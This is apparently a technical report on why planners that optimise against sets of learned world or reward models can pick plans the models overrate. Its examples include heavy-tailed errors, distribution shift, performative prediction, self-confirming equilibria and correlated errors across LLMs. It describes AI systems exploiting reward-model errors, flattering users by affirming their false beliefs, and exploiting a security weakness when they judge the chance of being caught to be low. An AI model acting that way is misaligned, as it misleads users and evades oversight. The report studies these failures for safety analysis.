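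Suppose the true values of the million plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same standard deviation but follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example. On average, the chosen plan's score then exceeds its true value by about 80, and its true value is less than 0.1 standard deviations above the mean of all the plans. With normal errors, its true value would be 3.4 standard deviations above the mean.

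Heavy-tailed errors do little harm when they are independent across models. If the million plans are equally good and ten models have independent errors of this kind, the lowest score of the chosen plan is only about 0.5 too high, because ten huge errors almost never fall on the same plan. If the ten models share the same error, that score is again about 80 too high, so heavy tails make shared errors far more harmful.

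Light tails are no guarantee of a good result if the errors depend on true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. A score of 10 can come from a true value of 10, which has a chance of about one in $10^{23}$, or from a mediocre answer with an error of 9 or more, which is vastly more likely. Raising the bar therefore fills the accepted group with mediocre answers. (Kwa and colleagues put their average true value at 0 in the limit. It should be 1, because answers at the top of the range need the smallest error, but the group stays mediocre either way.)

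To investigate whether real errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of plots was ambiguous. However, they measured scores rather than errors, and these models rate texts, not plans in the world. They also point out that in earlier experiments, quality fell as optimisation against a learned score continued, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Their best guess is that the errors depend on quality.

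Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors have light tails and show that, with $K$ candidates and an error variance of $v$ after averaging, the winner's expected overestimate is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, leaving aside any constant offset. For a million candidates and $v = 1$, this is 5.3, close to the 4.9 above. The bound also covers adaptive search, but only if the errors still meet the same assumptions conditional on the search's history. A planner violates that condition if it learns from earlier scores where its models overestimate.

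Limiting the scores removes the tail. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded rewards where the real stakes allow it. Dalrymple and colleagues require bounded safety specifications for a related reason, which is that the planner gains nothing by searching further once a plan fully satisfies the specification. But a bounded score can still be wrong by its whole range, so a plan that all the models rate 99.9% safe may be certain to cause harm.

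### Uniform and average error bounds

One condition makes the guarantee nearly immune to search. Suppose that a single model $\hat m$ in the set is within $\epsilon$ of the truth for every policy. Then, for whatever policy $\pi$ the planner chooses,

$$\min_{m \in M} V(\pi, m) \le V(\pi, \hat m) \le V(\pi, e) + \epsilon$$

The floor is therefore at most $\epsilon$ too high. The proof doesn't depend on the number of plans, so the same bound holds whether a planner searches ten plans or a billion. The proof also uses only half of the assumption, the limit on how much $\hat m$ overrates a policy, so $\hat m$ may underrate policies by any amount. The model can even differ from policy to policy, as long as every policy has some model that overrates it by at most $\epsilon$. This is the coverage condition again, with a margin, applied to all policies at once.

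An average error bound gives no such protection. Suppose there are a million plans, and all the models are exactly right about every plan except one, which they all overrate by 100. Their average error is one ten-thousandth, but a planner that searches all the plans will choose the overrated one unless another plan is actually better by about 100.

Modellers usually test a model on data that an earlier policy produced, so they measure its average error over the situations which that policy visited. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error in a policy's value is the sum over time of the model's errors in each situation, weighted by how often that same policy reaches the situation in the real world. A model can have a small error in the situations that the old policy visited and a large one in those that the new policy will visit.

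They also bound how far a test result for one policy carries over to another. Suppose that in any situation the new policy acts differently from the tested one with probability at most $\delta$, and that each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Over $H$ steps, the bound on the value error then grows by at most $\delta H(H+1)(H+2)/6$. For a task of 100 steps, keeping this below 1% of the highest possible total would require the new policy to differ in no more than about one choice in 170,000. A planner that has found a much better policy will differ from the tested one far more often than that.

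Uniform accuracy is hard to reach over long horizons. Zhu and colleagues bound the value error over $H$ steps by $\epsilon_p H(H-1)/2$ when the model's rewards are exact and its transition probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon_p$ for any event in any situation. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is about 50 out of a possible 1,000 if $\epsilon_p$ is one in ten thousand, and about 500 if it is one in a thousand. Small errors can actually build up at this rate, because an early mistake can spoil every later reward.

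### Planners that do not optimise exactly

A guarantee that holds to within $\epsilon$ is about the chosen plan's value and doesn't mean that the agent will choose well. Zhu and colleagues give a counterexample with three actions, whose true rewards are 0, 0 and some positive number $c$. The agent's model is exact except that it gives the first action a reward of $\epsilon$. The agent follows a strange rule, taking the second action if the first one's predicted reward is positive and the third action otherwise. It would earn $c$ with the true model but earns nothing with this one, however small $\epsilon$ is.

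The floor holds in this example, since the model predicts 0 for the second action and the agent gets 0. The agent loses the reward it would have earned with a perfect model. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for planners that do nearly as well as possible according to their model. If the planner's policy is within $\delta_p$ of the best policy in the model, and the model is within $\epsilon$ of the truth for every policy, the planner falls at most $2\epsilon + \delta_p$ short of the best real result. The strange agent falls short by $c$ in the model too, so $\delta_p$ is $c$ and the bound isn't useful for it.

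Nobody would build that agent on purpose, but planners for hard problems all take shortcuts, such as discarding options early or stopping when time runs out. With these shortcuts, a tiny change in one predicted number can send the search down a different branch. Zhu and colleagues also prove that watching an agent fail, however many times it repeats the task, may not show whether its model or its decision rule was at fault, because telling them apart can require actions that the agent never tries.

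Their remedy is to follow the world model's proposal only when its predicted advantage over a reference behaviour is larger than a bound on the error in that comparison. They tested a version of this rule on language-model agents that use software tools. A second model served as the world model, predicting the results of each call and proposing changes. On one benchmark of function calls, an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 69% of tasks alone, 22.5% when it accepted every proposed change, and 78% with the selective rule. On two other benchmarks, accepting every change did slightly better than the agent alone, so whether the same world model's proposals helped or harmed depended on the benchmark.

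The error bounds in these tests were calibrated on a sample of earlier requests, so they are valid on average over similar requests. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may not hold for the requests that pass the test. A planner that generated thousands of proposals and kept the best would select for cases where the bound is too small.

### How wrong is the model at each step?

Dalrymple and colleagues use the bound of $(1-\epsilon)^n$ described earlier to answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. Here $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the chance that the world model is wrong at any one of $n$ steps. For 1,000 steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001, the bound is about 90%.

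The arithmetic is sound if $\epsilon$ limits the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right up to then. But $\epsilon$ depends on the plan. A fish farm's model might fail on one day in 10,000 under the usual routine and on one day in 100 with an untried feed. If the chosen plan uses the new feed throughout, the bound for 1,000 days is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. If it uses the new feed on just 100 of those days, the bound is still only 33%.

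These figures are lower bounds on safety, because the calculation treats any error in the model as fatal, and most errors about fish will do no harm. A plan with a bound of 0.004% may still be safe, but a bound that low provides practically none of the assurance the proof was supposed to give.

The search for a provable plan can itself raise $\epsilon$. Suppose one candidate plan in 10,000 exploits a mistake in the world model, and all such plans pass verification. If half of the other candidates also pass, only about one in 5,000 passing plans depends on the mistake. If the task is so demanding that just one in 100,000 of the other candidates passes, about 91% of passing plans depend on the mistake, although the model is the same and the verifier has made no error. The problem gets worse as tasks get harder, and people would most want a powerful planner for hard tasks.

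A uniform bound, meaning a value of $\epsilon$ that held for every situation any plan could bring about, would repair the argument. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something like this when they require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, conservatively where possible. An $\epsilon$ estimated from past operation is not a uniform bound. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and that developers should assume the conditions of use will differ from those of testing.

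## How a planner's own actions lead outside its models

A planner can create unprecedented situations by acting where its models have no data, by changing how other people behave, or by building things as complicated as itself. It can also collect data that make a wrong model look right.

### New policies reach new situations

Suppose a fish farm has 100 tanks, with 15 fish per cubic metre in 99 of them and 40 in the other. Oxygen crashes on half of all nights in the crowded tank and never in the others. The farm's planner uses models that differ about growth and prices, but none includes crowding as a cause of crashes. However much data the farm collects, the best-fitting model gives every tank a 0.5% chance of a crash each night, which is correct on average across the farm. Crowding every tank therefore seems to more than double the harvest at no extra risk. When the planner crowds them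 all, oxygen crashes in about half the tanks each night, a hundred times as many as predicted.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far a new policy $\pi$ departs from the data with a mismatch factor:

$$c_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{D_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

Here $D_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the new policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\nu(s,a)$ is how often the training data contain that combination. For the farm, the factor is 100, because crowded tanks go from 1% of cases in the training data to all cases under the new policy. If the farm had never crowded a tank, the factor would be infinite.

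They prove that a planner that finds the best policy in its model falls short of any other policy $\pi'$ by at most

$$\frac{c_\pi + c_{\pi'}}{2}\, H\, \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the model's average error on the training data and $H$ depends on the discount factor and the range of costs. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and costs between 0 and 1 per step, $H$ is 90 and the highest possible total cost is 10. To keep the new policy's part of the bound below 1% of that total, $\epsilon$ has to be below one in 450 if the factor is 1, and below one in 45,000 if it is 100. The bound is tight, since in some cases the loss is exactly this large.

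If the model class contains the true system, enough data will bring $\epsilon$ down to zero, and a finite mismatch factor then does no harm. Otherwise, $\epsilon$ never falls below the smallest average error the class allows, and the mismatch factor still multiplies the remaining error.

Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter. They fitted models to three kinds of data: flights by an expert controller, the same flights with noise in the controls, and small random deviations from the desired path. In each of two hovering tasks, a controller that planned with such a model did well with only one of the three kinds of data, while controllers that kept collecting data under their own policies did well with all three.

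The expert controller also had trouble. It relied on an approximation that is accurate near a steady hover, but noise and a control delay kept pushing the helicopter into states where the approximation was worse. The controller had no incentive to enter those states, but a planner can have one. Ross and Bagnell point out that a model may badly underestimate costs in states with little data, which attracts the planner to them, as the selection effect would suggest.

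A set of models helps here if the models extrapolate differently. If crowding had caused crashes in one of the farm's models, the crowded plan's lowest value across the set would have been lower.

### People who respond to the plan

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour once they expect the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a simple example in which unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, but the government thinks that inflation itself lowers unemployment. The government wants to minimise the sum of the squared inflation and unemployment rates.

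Let unemployment be 5% when inflation matches expectations, and let each point of surprise inflation lower it by half a point. While the government aims for zero inflation, random surprises reveal the half-point effect. Its fitted model then predicts that 2% inflation would bring unemployment down to 4%. But the public foresees the new policy, so there is no surprise and unemployment stays at 5%. The government refits its model and tries again. Leaving out the random shocks, this gives:

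| | Inflation | Predicted unemployment | Actual unemployment | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 5% | 5% | 25 | 25 |
| After first fit | 2% | 4% | 5% | 20 | 29 |
| After second fit | 2.4% | 4.8% | 5% | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| In the long run | 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 31.25 | 31.25 |

In the long run the model fits the data perfectly, and the country is worse off than at the start. The government doesn't go back, because its model now predicts that zero inflation would mean 6.25% unemployment.

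Caution about how much inflation lowers unemployment would not have helped much. Suppose the government starts with three models, in which a point of inflation lowers unemployment by 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 points. Using the max-min rule, it chooses inflation of about 1.7%, which guarantees a loss of at most 21.6 if one of the models is right. The actual loss is 28.0, because all three models leave out the public's expectations and so underestimate the loss.

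Forecasts can have the same effect as policies. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. One of their examples is a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, notes that such effects can make a prediction inaccurate or self-fulfilling.

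Their second example, a biased coin whose odds depend on the forecast, can be applied to the bank. Suppose 70% of risky applicants would default at the standard interest rate, and each point by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point to the default rate. If the bank forecasts 70%, then 75% default. It retrains and forecasts 75%, and 76.25% default. The forecasts settle at 76.7%, where they match the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call this a *performatively stable* point, since retraining on the resulting data returns the same model.

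A stable forecast isn't the most accurate one. If the bank forecast 90%, about 80% would default. The forecast would be 10 points too high, yet its average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170, because outcomes are easier to predict when they are more lopsided. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would gain by pushing more customers into default. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which finds the patterns in a population, from steering, which changes the population.

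Retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the population reacts only mildly to a change of model. Perdomo and colleagues show that without those conditions it may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any learning algorithm will converge to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But stability does not guarantee low loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

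Checking forecasts against outcomes may not reveal the problem. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can shape the data even when no feasible computation can distinguish its predictions from the true outcomes.

All this work is about a single deployed model that always produces the same response, but people may keep adapting. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a driverless car might cover a million miles safely in tests, but that this result might not hold once human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

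### A world that contains the planner

A planner that predicts by running a model needs enough computing power to run it. Suppose it can carry out a million operations per decision and uses them all. An exact model of a world that contains this planner would have to reproduce those million operations as well as the fish, the water and the buyers. That takes more than a million operations, so the planner can't run it. This limit is called *irreflexivity*.

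Two planners can't both have perfect models of each other. Each model would include the other planner's model of the first, so each planner would have a perfect model of itself, which is impossible. A planner that considers rewriting its own code or building a more capable successor faces the same obstacle.

So the true environment of such a planner is outside its model set, whatever the set contains. However, this argument assumes that predicting the planner's result requires repeating its computation, and some planners are easier to predict. If a planner deliberates for hours and always ends up feeding the fish twice a day, a one-line rule predicts it exactly. Irreflexivity also doesn't prevent a program from containing a full copy of its own code, though running the copy is difficult.

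Irreflexivity also implies nothing about the size or direction of the errors. A planner that can't foresee its next thousand decisions might still predict the farm's profit to within 1%. It could also use a model that allows its successor to take any available action. The lowest value under such a model may be discouragingly low, but it is a valid lower bound if the rest of the model is right, and the planner never has to simulate the successor.

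A planner can make large errors when copies of it are acting in the same world. Suppose 200 farms run the same planner. Fish sells for €5 a kilo and costs €4 to produce, and every extra tonne on the market lowers the price by a tenth of a cent per kilo. Each planner's models treat the other farms' output as fixed, so growing 10 more tonnes seems to lower the price by only one cent per kilo and looks profitable. But all 200 planners reason the same way, so the market gets 2,000 more tonnes, the price falls to €3, and every farm loses €1 on each kilo.

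All the models share this large error, but irreflexivity didn't cause it. Adding one assumption, that the other farms will do whatever this one does, would remove the error and take almost no computation. Irreflexivity guarantees only that a planner of this kind has to leave something out of its models or approximate it. Whether the models then overrate a plan depends on what the planner uses in its place.

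### Data that confirm a wrong model

The government in the inflation example ended up with data that fitted its model perfectly. Esponda and Pouzo define this kind of resting point in general. For a single decision maker, let $\sigma(x)$ be how often it takes action $x$, let $Q(\cdot \mid x)$ be the true distribution of consequences, and let $Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ be the distribution that model $\theta$ predicts. The misfit of a model is its relative entropy from the truth, weighted by how often the decision maker takes each action:

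$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, D\big(Q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A strategy $\sigma$ is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if some belief gives weight only to models with the lowest $K(\sigma, \theta)$ and makes every action that $\sigma$ uses optimal. A Nash equilibrium would instead require the predictions to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk–Nash equilibrium always exists when the numbers of actions and outcomes are finite, provided that the models don't all rule out something that can happen. They also prove that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria.

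An action that the decision maker never takes has zero weight, so a model can be wrong about it by any amount without fitting any worse.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to AI systems that flatter their users. In a version of its example with two actions and two models, an assistant can agree with a user's false belief or correct it. Users actually approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections.

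| | Approval if it agrees | Approval if it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% |
| Truth | 60% | 90% |

Neither model is true, because both assume that users must dislike about correction whatever they like about agreement. If the assistant always agrees, model A has a misfit of 0 and model B has a misfit of 0.08. The assistant then believes model A, under which agreeing is best, so always agreeing is an equilibrium. If it always corrects, the misfits are 0.55 for model A and 0.23 for model B. It then believes model B, under which correcting is best, so always correcting is also an equilibrium. An assistant that starts out agreeing will only ever see data that fit model A, so it will never find out about the 90%.

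The guarantee still holds in this trap, because the assistant gets the 60% approval that model A predicts for agreeing, but it misses the better action. The guarantee is more likely to fail if the observations leave out part of what matters. For example, if the user's false belief leads to harm that the assistant never observes, the data can keep supporting a model that overestimates the value of agreeing.

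Regular experiments don't always help either. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist that can charge 2 or 10. Customers buy 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so revenue is 68 or 20. The monopolist models demand as a straight line, but none of the lines it considers is steep enough to fit both points. If it always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units and revenue of 100 at the high price, which gives it a reason to switch. If it always charges 10, the best-fitting lines all predict more revenue at the low price.

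In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. It then expects revenue of about 66.7 from either price. Each time it tries the high price it gets 20, yet it continues to overestimate the revenue from that price.

### Whether a set of models breaks the trap

The assistant gets trapped because it acts on a single best-fitting model. Suppose it applies the max-min rule to both models instead. Either action alone guarantees only 40% approval. If the assistant can choose at random, it will agree half the time and correct half the time, which guarantees 50% under both models. It now collects data on both actions, and the data favour model B. After about 24 turns, model B will typically be about 19 times as probable as model A. If the assistant drops models with a probability below 5%, it then keeps only model B and corrects its users from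 then on.

The set breaks the trap here only because hedging makes the assistant try both actions. If the assistant had to act the same way every time, the two actions would tie at 40%. If it happened to choose agreeing, the evidence would count against model B, which would fall below the 5% cutoff after about 36 agreements. With a cutoff of one in a million, model B would stay in the set for about 170 agreements. In either case, the set would only delay the trap.

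Caution can also trap a planner. Suppose long experience has shown that a farm's usual feed is worth 5, while an untried feed could be worth anything from 2 to 9 and is actually worth 8. A planner that averages those possibilities expects 5.5, so it tries the new feed and learns its true value. A max-min planner compares the worst cases, 5 and 2, and stays with the usual feed forever, even though the true model is in its set.

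Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, prove more generally that the more averse people are to unknown probabilities, the larger the set of equilibria in which they can get stuck. They get stuck because they learn the payoffs of familiar strategies but not those of the alternatives. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, argue that this aversion tends to discourage experiments and makes people more likely to end up in "certainty traps".

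Formenti extends the analysis to players who fear that all their models are wrong. More informative feedback shrinks the set of equilibria, but more aversion to uncertainty no longer always enlarges it. A certainty trap is the safer kind of trap because the planner's floor of 5 is correct, even though it misses the better feed.

### The experiments in *Epistemic Traps*

Xu and colleagues tested their theory on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They did not train the models during the experiments. Each prompt included the last ten choices and their rewards, and they treated this history as the source of the model's current beliefs.

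In one experiment, users stated false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between agreeing and correcting. Each choice earned a point with a fixed probability. The researchers varied the two probabilities over a grid of 100 combinations and ran 50 turns for each, with ten repetitions. Their theory predicts four regions, divided at 50%:

| Reward for correcting | Reward for agreeing | Prediction | Result |
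|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Always corrects | Median rate of agreement near zero |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Always agrees | Almost total agreement |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Settles on either | Wide variation between runs |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Keeps switching | Most frequent switching |

The results match the predictions, but a learner with the right kind of model would produce the same pattern. Suppose an assistant estimates the two reward probabilities separately, starts both estimates at 50%, always picks the action with the higher estimate, and forgets anything older than ten turns. If both true probabilities are above 50%, it will usually stay with the action it tries first, because the other estimate remains at 50%. If both are below 50%, the estimate for whichever action it is taking soon falls, so it switches back and forth. The experiment therefore can't separate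 the effects of a misspecified model from those of a short memory and a lack of exploration. The correctly specified agent that Xu and colleagues use for comparison doesn't resolve this, because it already knows both probabilities.

A different test could distinguish these two kinds of learner by showing the model a history of 90 agreements, 54 of them rewarded, and ten corrections, nine of them rewarded. A learner that treats agreement and correction as opposites would estimate that agreeing is rewarded 55% of the time and correcting 45%, so it would agree. A learner that estimates the two rates separately would get 60% for agreeing and 90% for correcting, so it would correct the user.

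The other experiment was a security game in which reporting a weakness earned 10 points. Exploiting it earned 100, or lost 100 if the system caught the model. Exploiting was therefore the better choice only if the chance of getting caught was below 45%. The researchers varied the true chance from 0 to 100% and used three prompts to create three kinds of agent. The overconfident agents exploited almost every time, even when the system always caught them. The pessimistic agents almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. The third kind exploited less as the risk rose.

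Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's built-in beliefs rather than on the real risk, but they had written those beliefs into the prompts. The overconfident agent's prompt put the risk below 10% and included the words "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The experiment shows that language models will follow such an instruction through dozens of failures. It provides little evidence that they would keep beliefs acquired in training in the same way.

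The mathematics doesn't depend on the experiments, and it implies that a max-min planner can choose a harmful action when its models omit the true risk. If its models put the risk of getting caught anywhere from 10% to 60%, the planner would expect −20 points from exploiting in the worst case and would always report. If the highest risk in its models were 10%, it would expect 80 points in the worst case and would always exploit. With a true risk of 90%, it would then lose 80 points per attempt on average. Bayes' rule alone would not reveal the error, because it only compares the models with one another. Even a crude check of fit would reveal it, since the planner would expect to be caught at most once in ten attempts on average but would be caught nine times.

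As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose building agents that can't form beliefs optimistic enough to justify unsafe actions. In this report's terms, this secures coverage by making every model pessimistic. The designers still have to know how much pessimism is enough, which depends on the stakes. If a successful exploit earned 1,000 points instead of 100, it would be worth trying at any risk below 90%, so an agent that put the risk at 60% would go ahead.

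### Is the planner driven outside its models?

All of these mechanisms can operate even when the planner gains nothing from its own errors. Noise pushed the helicopter into unfamiliar states, and the public would have adjusted its expectations to any inflation policy. Computing power limits self-prediction, and the flattering assistant stayed in its trap even though it would have earned more outside.

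Whether a planner acts for an expected gain affects the direction of its models' error. A planner that reaches a new situation by accident may find that its models are too pessimistic about it, and then its floor holds. But with the crowded tanks, the inflation policy and the monopolist's high price, the planner chose the action because its models overestimated the result. Steering also depends on a gain, since the bank distorts its forecasts only if it is rewarded for accuracy and can anticipate how customers will react. Other people may also gain from a planner's errors, and a competitor who knows what the planner's models leave out can look for ways to exploit the omissions.

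The effect of greater capability varies. A more capable planner can carry out plans that differ more from anything in its data, but it may also have better models. In Ross and Bagnell's bound, the mismatch factor multiplies the model error, so if the factor rises from 100 to 10,000, the error has to shrink a hundredfold to keep that part of the bound the same. Responses to a system's forecasts grow more with its reach than with its intelligence, since a forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. Extra computing power doesn't remove the limit on self-prediction, because the planner that has to be predicted grows too. With self-confirming data, more data of the same kind make a wrong model look more certain, but a planner that is better at designing experiments is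 more likely to discover the error.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that safety tests are not enough and that strong guarantees need a world model, partly because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. But a world model fitted to past data has the same weakness as the tests. The farm's models were right about the average number of crashes, and the government's model was right about surprise inflation, until the planners acted on them.

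## Cases in which whole sets of models were wrong together

Several models can share an error because they rely on the same data, simplify the world in the same way, or leave out the same mechanism. All three have happened, in fields including machine learning, climate science, physics and weapons testing. In some of these cases a search picked out the error, as the statistics of selection predict, but in others nobody was optimising anything.

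### Reward models trained on the same preferences

The experiment closest to a planner facing a set of models is about training language models. Developers often use a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how much people will like an answer. The language model learns to produce answers with high scores, so training favors answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) tested whether several reward models together are harder to exploit than one.

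Researchers trained five copies of a language model from scratch, using different random seeds and different samples of the same web text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on examples of the task to get 25 reward models. They repeated this at three model sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are faithful to their source. The 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more in which answer they rated best. For the first two tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers from 16 candidates more than half the time.

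In one test, averaging five reward models selected better summaries than using one. The largest reward models chose the best of many candidate summaries, and a still larger reward model compared that choice with an unselected summary. It rated the chosen summary better 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with the average of five from different runs.

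Five reward models from different runs had errors in common because they shared training data, and training an assistant against their average amplified those errors considerably. The assistant formatted about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. Summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that such ensembles measure uncertainty well near their training data, but that further away all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

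The larger reward model that judged the results had learned from the same preference data, so it might have shared the errors. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

Using the minimum of the five scores instead of the average, as the max-min rule does, might have prevented some of this. Only three of the five reward models led to that many lists when used alone, so the other two might have reduced the number of lists. All five favoured short summaries without numbers, so the minimum would probably have changed little there. The researchers tried the minimum, and it was slightly better than the average for the smaller reward models on Reddit posts, but worse than the alternatives overall. They first had to make the scores comparable, because a reward model that learns from comparisons has no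 natural zero. Adding 10 to its score for every answer to a question changes none of the comparisons. Unless the models share a zero, the lowest score may just come from the model whose scores are generally lowest.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when reward models are averaged, training converges, as their number grows, on the behaviour that their mean score favours, so any bias they all share remains.

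### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may not be independent even if they are trained separately. Kim and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) for 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another and 20 on a résumé-rating task. On the leaderboards, they counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The models agreed substantially, and more accurate models agreed more. Two versions of Llama, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, which amounted to about 22% of all the questions.

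Wrong answer keys could explain part of the trend with accuracy. Suppose that 5% of four-option questions have the wrong key and that models otherwise make independent mistakes. Two models that get 60% of the answers right would agree on 37% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the 33% expected by chance. Two models that get 95% right would agree on 91% of such questions, because most of their answers marked wrong would be correct. The résumé task has a similar weakness, since an error in the human rating affects the measured error of every model. But wrong keys can't explain the results for the Google and Writer models unless they affect about a fifth of the test.

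Goel and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Among the later studies that *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites is one whose title puts the problem as "Nine judges, two effective votes". The idea of an effective number comes from statistics. If the errors of $n$ models all have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of

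$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to bring this down to two, and no number of further judges would bring it above 2.3.

The effective number measures how much averaging the models helps, not whether any of them is pessimistic enough about the chosen plan. A set of nine models with an effective number of two might include such a model even if a set of nine independent models did not. No search was run against the models in Kim's study, so the study shows that models share errors but not whether a planner would tend to choose plans that rely on those errors.

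### Planners that search inside learned world models

There is plenty of evidence that a planner can exploit a single world model. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes how a search over actions can favour inputs unlike the training data, where the model's predictions are too optimistic. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) compares the resulting plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to fool a network. It measures how often two standard search methods produce such plans on publicly released world models. The models could not recognise these plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) works out when a model's errors reverse the ranking of two policies, and notes that a planner that learns only inside a model gets no correction from trial and error.

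A pessimistic planner scores each action by a lower bound on its utility, which *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) calls the standard remedy where data are limited. These experiments don't settle whether several world models would overrate the same plan, because a planner can exploit an error that only one model has. A direct test would train ten world models, let a planner maximise the lowest of their ten scores, carry out the plan and compare the result with that lowest score. It would also need plans chosen without a search, to measure how much of any shortfall the search caused.

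Image classifiers trained on separate data can still make the same errors. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes to an image that fool one classifier often fool others, including classifiers trained on a different set of images. This gives some reason to expect shared errors among world models, though the result may not carry over because world models predict consequences rather than labels.

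### Climate models with common simplifications

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes that are much larger than most clouds, so it has to approximate the clouds' effects. Research centres borrow such approximations from one another, and sometimes whole blocks of code. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, questioned the usual practice of treating different models as independent evidence. They compared 24 models' simulations of the twentieth-century climate and estimated the effective number in two ways. Both gave a number much smaller than 24. (With the formula above, a correlation of just 0.1 would reduce 24 models to about seven.)

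Pennell and Reichler found that each additional climate model contributed less new information than the one before, and they warn that climate predictions may be overconfident as a result. Models from the same centre explain only part of this overlap, because there were similarities across all the models. These similarities probably come from shared simplifications, although the centres also develop their models against much of the same data. No planner was choosing policies by the models' scores, and the result doesn't show that the models' errors would make any particular policy look too good.

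Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found that the error of the models' average falls as models are added, roughly in proportion to $1/N^a$, where $N$ is the number of models and $a$ is between 0.6 and 1. Independent random errors would give $a = 0.5$. They took the faster fall as a sign of systematic bias. If so, much of that bias must differ from model to model, because averaging can't remove an error that all the models share.

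### Measurements of the speed of light

Between 1935 and 1941, several experiments gave values for the speed of light that agreed closely and were all too low. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, tells the story, with these figures:

| | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 |
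| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

The modern value for the speed of light is about 299,792.5 km/s, which is above all the ranges from before 1950. The physicist Raymond Birge, who had recommended 299,776, later reviewed eight results that six investigators had obtained by four quite different methods. The results agreed about twice as well as their stated errors should have allowed. Birge attributed this to investigators knowing that a new apparatus always has faults at first, and looking for them only until the result comes close to the accepted value.

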